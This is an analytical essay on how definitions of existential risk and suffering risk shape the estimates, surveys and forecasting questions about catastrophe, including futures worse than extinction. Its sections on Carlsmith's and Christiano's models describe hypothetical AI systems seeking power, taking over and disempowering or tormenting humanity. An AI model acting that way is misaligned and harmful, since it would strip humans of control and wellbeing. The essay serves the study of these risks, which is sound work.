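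A fate can be worse than death without involving suffering if other things can also be bad in themselves. On some views, a vast population that had lost all freedom and dignity but felt content might be worse off than if they had never lived. This future would then be a hyperexistential catastrophe without being a suffering catastrophe.

The claim that all s-risks are hyperexistential is harder to accept. In the mixed universe, astronomically many beings suffer, and their fates may well be worse than death. But if k is below 3, the universe as a whole is better than extinction. "Fates worse than death" can refer either to the victims' lives or to the value of the whole future, and only the first reading then makes the mixed universe hyperexistential. The severity of the suffering also matters. A universe full of mildly unhappy beings could contain more suffering than Earth's entire history,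 but their lives might still be worth living.

Some people avoid the ambiguity by reserving "s-risk" for futures worse than extinction. In a forum discussion, *question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks*, someone who has researched how to reduce s-risks says they use the term for astronomical suffering that makes the value of the future negative. They would call anything less a "catastrophic suffering risk". The person who asked the question found this odd, because adding "catastrophic" makes a suffering risk sound worse, but the longer term refers to something milder.

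Under this stricter usage, the subset position is much easier to defend. A permanent future worth less than 0 has lost more than the entire value of the best future, so it is an existential catastrophe under a lost-potential definition, as long as a good future was possible. The mixed universe would be an s-risk only if k were above 3, in which case it would also be an existential catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about subsets and overlaps is therefore about how bad a future has to be to be called an s-risk.

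### The dispute over broad terms

Critics of the original definition of s-risk objected that it covered both hells and near-utopias because it used an absolute amount of suffering. Bostrom's definition of existential risk instead requires a drastic loss relative to humanity's potential. If existential risk also had an absolute threshold, it would include delaying space settlement by a few minutes, because reaching one fewer star system out of 10^20 could mean losing more happiness than Earth has ever contained. Nobody would put that delay in the same category as extinction.

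The objection applies even to people who care only about suffering. They should still pay little attention to a few headaches in a utopia if there is a realistic chance of a universe full of torture. The critics wanted a term for risks that people could broadly agree would make the future bad if they came true.

Some suffering-focused thinkers reply that "existential risk" has the same fault, since it covers both painless extinction and a permanent hell, which are enormously different morally on many ethical views. Extinction is comparable in importance to the worst dystopias only if most of what matters is the good that both would prevent. People who give suffering more weight, or who think there is no need to create happy lives, have little reason to accept that premise.

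Both complaints are reasonable, but only one has led to a change in definition. The Center's new wording is relative, as the critics wanted, and excludes the headaches in any world where much worse suffering is a realistic possibility. It can still include some good futures. Suppose people expect 0.1% of the future to be suffering, and it turns out to be 1% suffering and 99% happiness. That is ten times the expected suffering, so it could well be significant, yet the future is worth 0.98 if happiness and suffering are weighted equally. The other complaint hasn't changed the usual definitions of existential risk, which still put extinction and hell in one category.

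### Verdicts on the test futures

The table applies each kind of definition to the four test futures and shows which futures are suffering catastrophes under the Center's new wording. It assumes that the dystopias and the mixed future are permanent, that the bearable dystopia is worth 0.05 and the miserable one −1, and that the future had an expected value of 0.4 beforehand. The threshold for a loss is 90%. No definition covers all the futures with astronomical suffering and no others, and if suffering and happiness have equal weight, they all exclude the mixed future.

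| Future | Suffering catastrophe? | Extinction-only definition | Lost-potential definition | Expected-value definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Bearable dystopia | Not necessarily | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count (counts with a 50% threshold) |
| Miserable dystopia | Yes, if the scale is large enough | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Mixed future, one quarter suffering | Yes, unless people already expected far more suffering | Doesn't count | Counts only if k is above 2.6 | Counts only if k is above about 2.8 |

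## What individual estimates of existential risk count

The most quoted estimates of existential risk come from a few individuals. Some forecasters count only deaths, others count any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and a few don't name an event. In the discussion of his *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird remarks that forecasters often don't make clear what they are predicting, and says he would try to fix that before making their predictions easier to compare.

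### Totals for every kind of catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% would be "misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no time frame. Some of the dangers in his paper would arise only in the distant future, such as conquest by aliens that humanity meets after spreading between galaxies, so the figure may cover all of the future.

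By Bostrom's own definition, the 25% should include all four of his classes of disaster. He also says we can estimate our chances of creating a posthuman world by adding up the probabilities of the separate disasters and subtracting the sum from one, so the total includes permanent dictatorships. He gives no number for any class, but he thinks that a crunch, in which human life continues without ever reaching posthumanity, is much less likely than a bang, and that shrieks have "substantial probability". His egoistic upload, whose world might be worse than worthless, is a shriek. The 25% therefore includes some futures that are worse than worthless, though nobody can tell how many.

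Some of Bostrom's evidence bears on only part of this total. We see no sign of alien civilizations, which suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization visible across space is extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, civilizations at our stage usually fail, though Bostrom thinks we can't conclude very much from this yet because the step may well be behind us. A civilization that filled its galaxy with misery would presumably be as visible as a happy one. The absence of visible aliens may therefore be a reason to worry about extinction or permanent stagnation, but it is hardly a reason to worry about galaxy-wide misery.

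Bostrom's 2013 paper reports that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. This isn't a reduction from the earlier figure of 25%, which had no time limit. The range also describes other people's estimates, which may not follow Bostrom's definition.

In 2020, Ord estimated a one in six probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His definition includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. However, his table of risks divides the total by cause, so it doesn't show how much of the one in six is dystopia.

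The largest estimate in Ord's table is one in ten, for "unaligned artificial intelligence". Engineered pandemics get one in 30, as do unforeseen human-made risks. Ord doesn't estimate dystopia separately, but includes dystopian scenarios in "other anthropogenic risks", along with nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He gives the whole group one in 50, so the dystopias in this group get at most 2%. Ord says each of his figures could easily be three times too low or too high, so even this limit is very rough.

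Other lines can also include dystopias. An AI that seized control and kept people alive in misery would belong under unaligned AI, and an unforeseen technology might make a tyranny permanent. A dictator whose AI does exactly what he wants is harder to place. Ord concentrates on AI systems that seize control, but he also mentions a gradual slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. He doesn't specify whether his one-in-ten estimate includes either.

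Natural risks are easier to estimate. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives Ord's figure for them as a one in 10,000 chance per century of extinction or irrevocable collapse, and mentions that humanity has already survived 2,000 centuries. This record is good evidence about extinction but much weaker evidence about collapse, because for most of those centuries there was no civilization to collapse.

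In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord returned to four of the risks: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He repeated his original estimates for them and said that none had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in no clear direction. He gave no new numbers and didn't discuss the estimate that includes dystopias.

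Ord's estimate for AI was about one in ten in both 2020 and 2024, even though the scenario behind it had changed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents, trained to win against opponents. By 2024 they were language models, which he said were not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on didn't directly apply. He thought racing between companies had made matters worse and government interest had improved them. The later estimate could therefore cover a different mix of extinction and dystopia from the earlier one.

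People who repeat Ord's total sometimes narrow its meaning. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian politician Andrew Leigh defines extinction as "the complete loss of our species" and then cites Ord as putting the odds of such a catastrophe at one in six. Leigh later allows that a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover might belong in the same category, which is closer to what Ord meant. In Ord's view, the probability of extinction itself is at most one in six. Aird expected in 2020 that people would keep relying on Ord's figures for perhaps a dozen years, partly because there were so few others.

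### From lost control to a lost future

Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he made public in 2021, starts with what AI systems might do and only at the end asks whether the result is an existential catastrophe. He gives each of six steps a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation: 65%.
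2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use: 40%.
4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. They end up permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, and the sixth reduces this to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

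The sixth step in Carlsmith's argument is that humans losing control would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically have. This is close to Ord's definition. If humans do lose control, Carlsmith puts the chance that the future still keeps much of its value at 5%.

None of the six steps requires anyone to die or distinguishes between contented and miserable survivors. The estimate therefore includes extinction, comfortable survival under AI control, and survival in permanent misery, but the share of each is unknown. It excludes a human dictator with an obedient AI, because the fourth step requires AI systems to seek power in ways nobody intended.

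In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for deaths, takeover and an irreversibly bad future. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his breakdown. Its ten-year periods begin when people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from later systems that AI builds |
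| Most humans die within ten years | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% everything else |

The three main figures overlap, so their sum of 88% has no meaning. The 22% and the 20% both include the 11% for deaths caused by a takeover. The 46% includes everything in the first two rows once, plus a further 15%.

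Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly bad future includes 20% for most people dying within ten years. The remaining 26% consists of 11% for takeovers that most people survive and 15% for other ways of ruining the future. Most people are therefore alive after ten years in more than half of his irreversibly bad futures, and quoting only the 20% leaves these out.

Christiano lists permanent dystopia as one example of what the last 15% contains, along with humanity driving itself crazy and making unwise commitments. He gives no separate probability for dystopia, and some of the takeovers that people survive could also produce one. On his numbers, the chance of a dystopia with most people still alive could be anywhere from almost nothing to 26%. He gives no probability that such a future would be worse than extinction.

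His 20% is the probability that most humans die, which isn't quite a probability of extinction either. By "most humans" he means more than half, so a war that killed five billion people would count even if the survivors rebuilt civilization. He nevertheless includes the 9% for deaths without a takeover in the 46%, calling it "additional extinction probability". In the discussion of his estimates, he acknowledged that he had been imprecise in treating extinction and the death of most humans as very similar. He also asked people to read his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another.

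A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* objects that a future can be neither good nor irreversibly bad. The commenter imagines AI keeping one immortal dictator in power, and also a gamble with a 10% chance of a lasting utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under a cruel ruler, after which the gamble repeats. Utopia is almost certain to come eventually, but only after an expected nine cruel reigns (0.9 / 0.1), or nine thousand years of tyranny. Such a future isn't irreversibly ruined, so it would fall in the other 54%, together with the futures in which everything goes well.

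### A figure for dystopia alone

In a 2008 chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan published one of the few estimates for dystopia alone. He put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if the number falls to one.

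Caplan's event includes a totalitarian regime that lasts 1,500 years and then gives way to a flourishing civilization, which Ord's unrecoverable dystopia excludes because the loss is not permanent. Ord's category also covers dystopias without a totalitarian government, which Caplan's event leaves out, such as those that result from competition or from a harm that nobody recognises.

Caplan's 5% is the chance that the catastrophe begins within a thousand years, ten times the period covered by the one in 50 in Ord's table. Spread evenly over that time, 5% is about 0.5% per century. The actual risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, since it depends on when surveillance and other technologies of control arrive and on whether the world unites under one government.

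The estimate also doesn't show how much of the 5% is for outcomes worse than extinction. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse, but a totalitarian government could produce either the bearable dystopia or the miserable one.

### Figures for death alone

Two estimates from 2026 are much clearer about the event they cover. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He says he isn't claiming precision and chose a figure near 50% because several basic disagreements about AI remain open. He sets no deadline for the deaths; the two to ten years he mentions is the period when he thinks our actions will determine the outcome.

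*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a tweet by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who says AI could kill all humans and puts the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. This is closer to Irving's 50% than it looks, because "more than 10%" is a minimum and Irving's figure may include deaths after the next ten years.

Both estimates exclude every dystopia that people survive. The 50% of futures in which Irving doesn't expect AI to kill us could include the miserable dystopia as well as the best future humanity can reach. His estimate of existential risk from AI, in Ord's sense, would be 75% if he thought AI would permanently ruin half of those futures without killing everyone, but close to 50% if he thought nearly all of them would go well.

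### Doom without a definition

Such estimates are popularly called "P(doom)", the probability of doom. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford gives no time limit for the 10% and no definition of doom.

Another of Hinton's remarks suggests that he meant an outcome other than human extinction. He also told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken (Benthall 2026, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*). Chickens are very numerous and in no danger of extinction, but the Foundational Research Institute uses those in battery cages as its example of lives worse than non-existence. Taken literally, the comparison describes a future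 that could be far worse than non-existence, which an estimate of the probability of extinction would not count.

The phrase in Benthall's title comes from Samuel Marks, and Benthall asks which outcomes could be similarly bad to human extinction. He thinks AI domination of humanity raises this question, and treats it as a separate risk that needs its own evidence. The wording also fits poorly with futures far worse than extinction. Marks presumably wouldn't exclude a permanent hell, but if extinction is worth 0, a future worth −10,000 isn't similar in value. Adding "or worse" would make it clear that such futures are included.

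A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum page for Carlsmith's report, quotes a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours that put the risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at 1–10%. This estimate may include disasters from which the world would recover, since a catastrophe can be severe without being existential.

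An estimate can remain ambiguous even when its source defines doom. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from 2026, distinguishes a narrow meaning, extinction alone, from a broad one that adds outcomes making human life significantly and irreversibly worse, such as a stable dictatorship like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. It doesn't state which meaning the 17.42% refers to.

The post's calculation also mixes different events. The author's own reasoning gives 42.22%. The author then averages this with 0.88%, the median estimate from a survey of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gives the survey 60% of the weight:

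0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42.

If doom means extinction, the survey figure is too high, because extinction is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. This hardly matters, since even a survey figure of zero would give a result of 16.9%. Including dictatorships in doom could matter more. If the superforecasters would put a further 5% on permanent dictatorships that kill less than a tenth of humanity, adding this to the survey figure would raise the result by three percentage points.

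Even the post's broad meaning is narrower than Ord's in one respect. The author worries about locking in a future that seems utopian by the standards of 2026 but is far worse than it could have been, and treats this as a separate problem from doom. Ord would call such a future an existential catastrophe if little enough of humanity's potential remained.

Harford describes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions: tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. It wouldn't work for a prediction of permanent dystopia either, because nobody can observe that a regime will last forever. An objective measure would still clarify what a forecaster means.

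The table below lists the main estimates. "No separate figure" means the estimated event includes dystopias, but the author doesn't give a probability for them. None of the estimates covers only futures worse than extinction.

| Estimate | Event | Time span | Probability | Dystopias, including those worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | At least 25% | Included, no separate figure |
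| Bostrom, 2013, reporting others | Existential risk in total | This century | 10–20% | Depends on each forecaster's definition |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | Included, no separate figure |
| Ord, 2020 and 2024 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 1 in 10 | Included if unaligned AI causes them |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Included if AI is in control |
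| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly messed-up future | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% | Included if irreversible, no separate figure |
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government lasting 1,000 years or more | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% | The only outcome counted, if totalitarian |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | None given | About 50% | Excluded if people survive |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Excluded if people survive |
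| Hinton, 2026 | "Doom" | None reported | 10% "not unreasonable" | Unclear |

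## What surveys, tournaments and forecasting questions count

People who publish their own estimates choose which event to estimate, but the organisers of a survey or forecasting tournament choose it for everyone who takes part. Participants must all answer the same question, even if they fear different outcomes.

To see how survey questions count fears of something worse than extinction, suppose a respondent thinks AI could go badly in three ways. She puts 4% on AI killing everyone, 6% on AI taking control and keeping billions of people alive in misery for ever, and 5% on a human dictator using obedient AI to do the same. Her total is 15%, of which 11% is for futures worse than extinction.

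### Extinction or disempowerment

The best-known surveys are of researchers who publish on AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading venues. They did so in October 2023, and 2,778 people replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a question about the overall impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

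| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad impact on humanity | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

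The full wording of the event in the first three rows is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People whom an AI keeps in misery have clearly lost their power, so the imagined respondent can include her 6% as well as her 4%. The dictator's case is less clear. Nearly everyone has lost power under his rule, but it isn't obvious that the human *species* is disempowered when one of its members rules the rest. Her answer to the first question is therefore either 10% or 15%, depending on whether she counts the dictator.

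The version about human inability to control AI excludes the dictator, because he does control his AI, so she should answer 10%.

"Disempowerment" also covers the well-kept pets mentioned earlier, so two researchers could both answer 10%, one expecting pets and the other expecting torture.

### "Extremely bad" outcomes

The question in the last row of the table uses something closer to a scale of value. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day and divided 100% among possible long-run impacts on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". If the imagined respondent is sure that such machines are coming, she puts all of her 15% in the worst category, including the share she gives to the dictator outcome.

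This category has no lower limit, so it includes futures worse than extinction. But, like a lost-potential definition, it gives them the same label as extinction. The example in brackets also suggests that extinction is about as bad as an outcome can get.

The medians for all four questions were 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues suggest this might mean that most of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes is for extinction or a similar disempowerment, and not for less severe outcomes. They don't mention more severe outcomes.

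The words "on humanity" can also exclude some terrible futures. If humans flourished while trillions of digital minds suffered, someone who read the question literally could call the impact on humanity extremely good, however terrible the future was overall. The extinction questions don't count this future either, because humans would be neither dead nor disempowered.

Grace and colleagues did ask about tyranny separately, but they asked how much concern it deserved rather than how likely it was. Of the 1,345 people who rated a list of worrying scenarios, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. As the researchers acknowledge, a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the ratings don't show which reason people had. The scenario also didn't require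 the control to be permanent or worldwide.

### Earlier and later surveys

Bostrom's own term has also appeared in a survey. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and their paper is now online as Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of AI causing an "existential catastrophe" at around 20%, and technical researchers at around 7%.

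Respondents who knew Bostrom's definition would have included permanent dystopias. Others may have taken the term to mean extinction, the example Astral Codex Ten gives when explaining it. Philosophers of AI were presumably more likely to know the definition, so some of the gap between 20% and 7% could come from how respondents read the term.

In the 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues, the median probability that experts gave to an extremely catastrophic outcome was 5%. Astral Codex Ten instead reports that 5% of the experts predicted such an outcome, which could be true even if the other 95% ruled it out.

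Grace has led her survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts, the research project she leads, presents the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the project's October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she writes that her team has asked almost entirely the same questions every year, apart from small updates to task descriptions and some new questions. Extinction is therefore very likely still the worst outcome shown to the 2024 respondents, and their answers probably combine it with worse futures in the same way.

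### Counting deaths

Tournaments and forecasting platforms need events that somebody can check, so their questions usually count people. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks took part from June to October 2022.

The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The median AI expert gave 3% and 12%.

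Probably nothing in recorded history would meet even the threshold for a catastrophe, according to *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

The imagined respondent would answer 4% for extinction, and also 4% for catastrophe if neither the AI nor the dictator has to kill a tenth of humanity to take over. The 11% that worries her most would appear in neither forecast, and nobody comparing the two could tell that she had left it out.

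The population threshold also gives odd results when only a few thousand people survive. If an AI kept only 4,000 people alive and tortured them for ever, this would count as extinction under the tournament's definition, although it is worse than extinction. The definition would exclude a future in which an AI kept 6,000 people alive in comfort.

Subtracting 3% from 12% suggests that the AI experts put roughly 9% on a catastrophe with at least 5,000 survivors. The figure is approximate because the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. That 9% could include a world that recovers within a century, a permanent collapse and a permanent tyranny.

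The Metaculus forecast of about 4%, mentioned earlier, is for extinction as well, so it also leaves out every dystopia that people survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly panel of experts and forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Insider.gr, reprinting *Bloomberg*, reports that in late spring 2026 the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The threshold again excludes a dystopia that comes about with fewer deaths.

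Another of the panel's questions doesn't depend on deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists assessed AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. They could take misery and lost freedom into account. But the question covers one country for two decades, so the assessment would be the same for a tyranny that ends in the twenty-first year as for one that never ends.

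Some of the panel's numbers need even more careful reading because the Forecasting Research Institute asks members to predict what other members will say. Its first report presented one such result as an ordinary probability. After criticism, the Institute restored the original wording, which *Introducing LEAP* now uses too: the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the state of AI by 2030 best matches a scenario of rapid progress. This isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress, because members who all expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario could also be certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

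Other surveys use thresholds low enough to include events that are not existential. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of AI causing over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years, unless people introduce more safeguards. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if its losses exceeded $100 billion. Hinton's 10% estimate is for doom, a far more severe outcome.

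### Asking about the value of the future

Two surveys of people who work on AI risk come closer to the lost-potential definitions. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to about 117 people at organisations concerned with long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons:

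- humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%);
- AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

A permanent hell clearly fits this wording, and so does a future full of suffering digital minds, since the question isn't limited to humans. However, the wording also fits some good futures. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found it confusing because it could mean a future far better than the present but drastically short of what was possible, or one with "very negative utility". The respondent tried to choose a number in between, and would have answered higher for the first meaning alone and lower for the second.

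This is the most direct evidence from any of these surveys that a respondent noticed the problem. The respondent had something like a separate probability for a future with negative value, but could only report a compromise.

How much value counts as "drastically less" was also open to interpretation. In the discussion of the results, Bensinger said he meant a large relative loss, and that losing 10% of all the galaxies we could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Another forum user thought some people would regard 90% of the possible value as practically a win. If suffering and happiness have equal weight, the mixed future is worth half as much as the best future. Even that loss counts as an existential catastrophe on Bensinger's threshold, but it is smaller than the 90% loss used earlier as the threshold for lost-potential definitions.

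The imagined respondent would include 10% in her answer to Bensinger's second question, plus the chance of any good but disappointing future that results from AI not doing what people intended. She would leave out the dictator scenario, because the dictator's AI does exactly what he wants.

In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett sent a survey to 135 researchers and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The survey used Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, and counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median probability was 10% and the mean was 23%.

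That definition included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader objected that this groups using AI too much with using it too little. One of the organisers agreed and thought the grouping was reasonable, but said they should have made this clear in the instructions.

Respondents then assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and divided the probability among its possible causes. The survey described five:

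- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world and leaves a future with very little of what we value.
- Several AI systems seek influence and eventually make humans extinct or permanently powerless.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
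- Somebody misuses AI intentionally.

The medians for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers low, at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The imagined respondent's dictator belongs under misuse, with 5/15, or a third, of the probability, and the other two thirds belong under the scenarios in which AI takes control. But the survey divides catastrophes by cause rather than by outcome, so her answers wouldn't show that she expects misery in 11 cases out of 15 and extinction in only four. The organisers had written to the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers work on suffering risks. Anyone there who feared that people would neglect the suffering of digital minds could put this only under "other scenarios", and only if they thought it would destroy most of humanity's potential.

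### How much the wording changes the answers

In their surveys of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues ran an experiment by assigning the three extinction questions at random. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI is a special case of extinction caused by future AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Yet respondents gave the special case a median probability of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general case.

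Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain part of the 3.2-percentage-point gap between the means. But the gap is 2.7 times its standard error of about 1.2 points, which would be unusual if wording had no effect. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

Adding a time limit made less difference. The median stayed at 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and the mean was 14.4%. Researchers may think nearly all the danger comes within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit.

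The question about overall impact gave a mean of only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, well below the mean for any of the extinction questions. This is surprising because "extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and any terrible disempowerment, along with whatever else people consider extremely bad. Respondents also assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which would normally make a disaster caused by AI more likely. The mean fell from 14% in 2022, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, so researchers appear to have become more optimistic by one measure but not the other.

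One possible explanation is that people give each category less when they have to divide 100% among several. Another, from a comment on *AI Impacts Survey*, a forum post about the results, is that some respondents may believe severe disempowerment would be good. A researcher who expects a wise AI to take over and govern well could put 30% on disempowerment and almost nothing on extremely bad outcomes. If many people think this way, the answers to the extinction questions include futures above 0, as well as extinction and futures below 0.

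AI Impacts considers the results robust because every version had a median of at least 5%, which is fair as a description of the medians. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to the framing of the questions and to the survey's funding. The medians address part of this criticism. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so the result isn't due to people with strong prior concerns. But the means differ by more than a factor of two, and because all four versions use extinction as the example of a terrible outcome, their agreement isn't evidence about worse outcomes.

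In the same survey, wording also had large effects on questions unrelated to catastrophe. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

Effects can be far larger among people with less training. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude lower, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, but is unlikely to be so extreme, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers.

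Comparisons between separate surveys are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The wording had changed slightly, and people chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. Because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey, no one can tell how much of the difference is due to wording.

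The second question in Bensinger's survey covers only AI that fails to do what people intended, while the survey by Clarke and colleagues also includes misuse and war. The broader event should be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%, against 30% for Bensinger's question. Part of the difference comes from who replied, since the five people from MIRI in Bensinger's survey gave a mean estimate of 80%. Without them and the people who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's median was still 26%.

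The answer format may have mattered too. Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal, whereas Bensinger asked for a number. One of the organisers suspected that some people read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, and thought that the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely.

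The clearest evidence comes from respondents who answered Bensinger's second question twice, under different readings. One person gave 50% but said the most plausible narrow reading would make it about 15%. Another gave 56% when reading the question as being about AI doing things that are bad for the future, and 38% for what it literally asked. A third went from 96% to 85%. Their beliefs about the future were the same for both answers, so the whole difference comes from how they read the question.

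None of these comparisons tested whether answers change when a question mentions an outcome worse than extinction. If naming a specific route to disaster can raise the mean by three points, naming permanent misery might well make respondents consider futures they would otherwise have overlooked. For the same reason, it might also make them overestimate how likely those futures are.

The table shows how the imagined respondent would have to answer each question. The answers assume that all three of her disasters would happen within the question's time limit and that neither takeover would kill a tenth of humanity.

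| Question | Worst outcome named | Outcomes left without a place | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI advances | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Non-human suffering while humans do well; human dictatorships are unclear | 10% or 15% |
| Grace and colleagues, inability to control AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human dictatorships with obedient AI; non-human suffering while humans do well | 10% |
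| Grace and colleagues, overall impact | "Extremely bad", with extinction as the example | Non-human suffering while humans do well | 15% |
| Persuasion tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Every future with more survivors | 4% |
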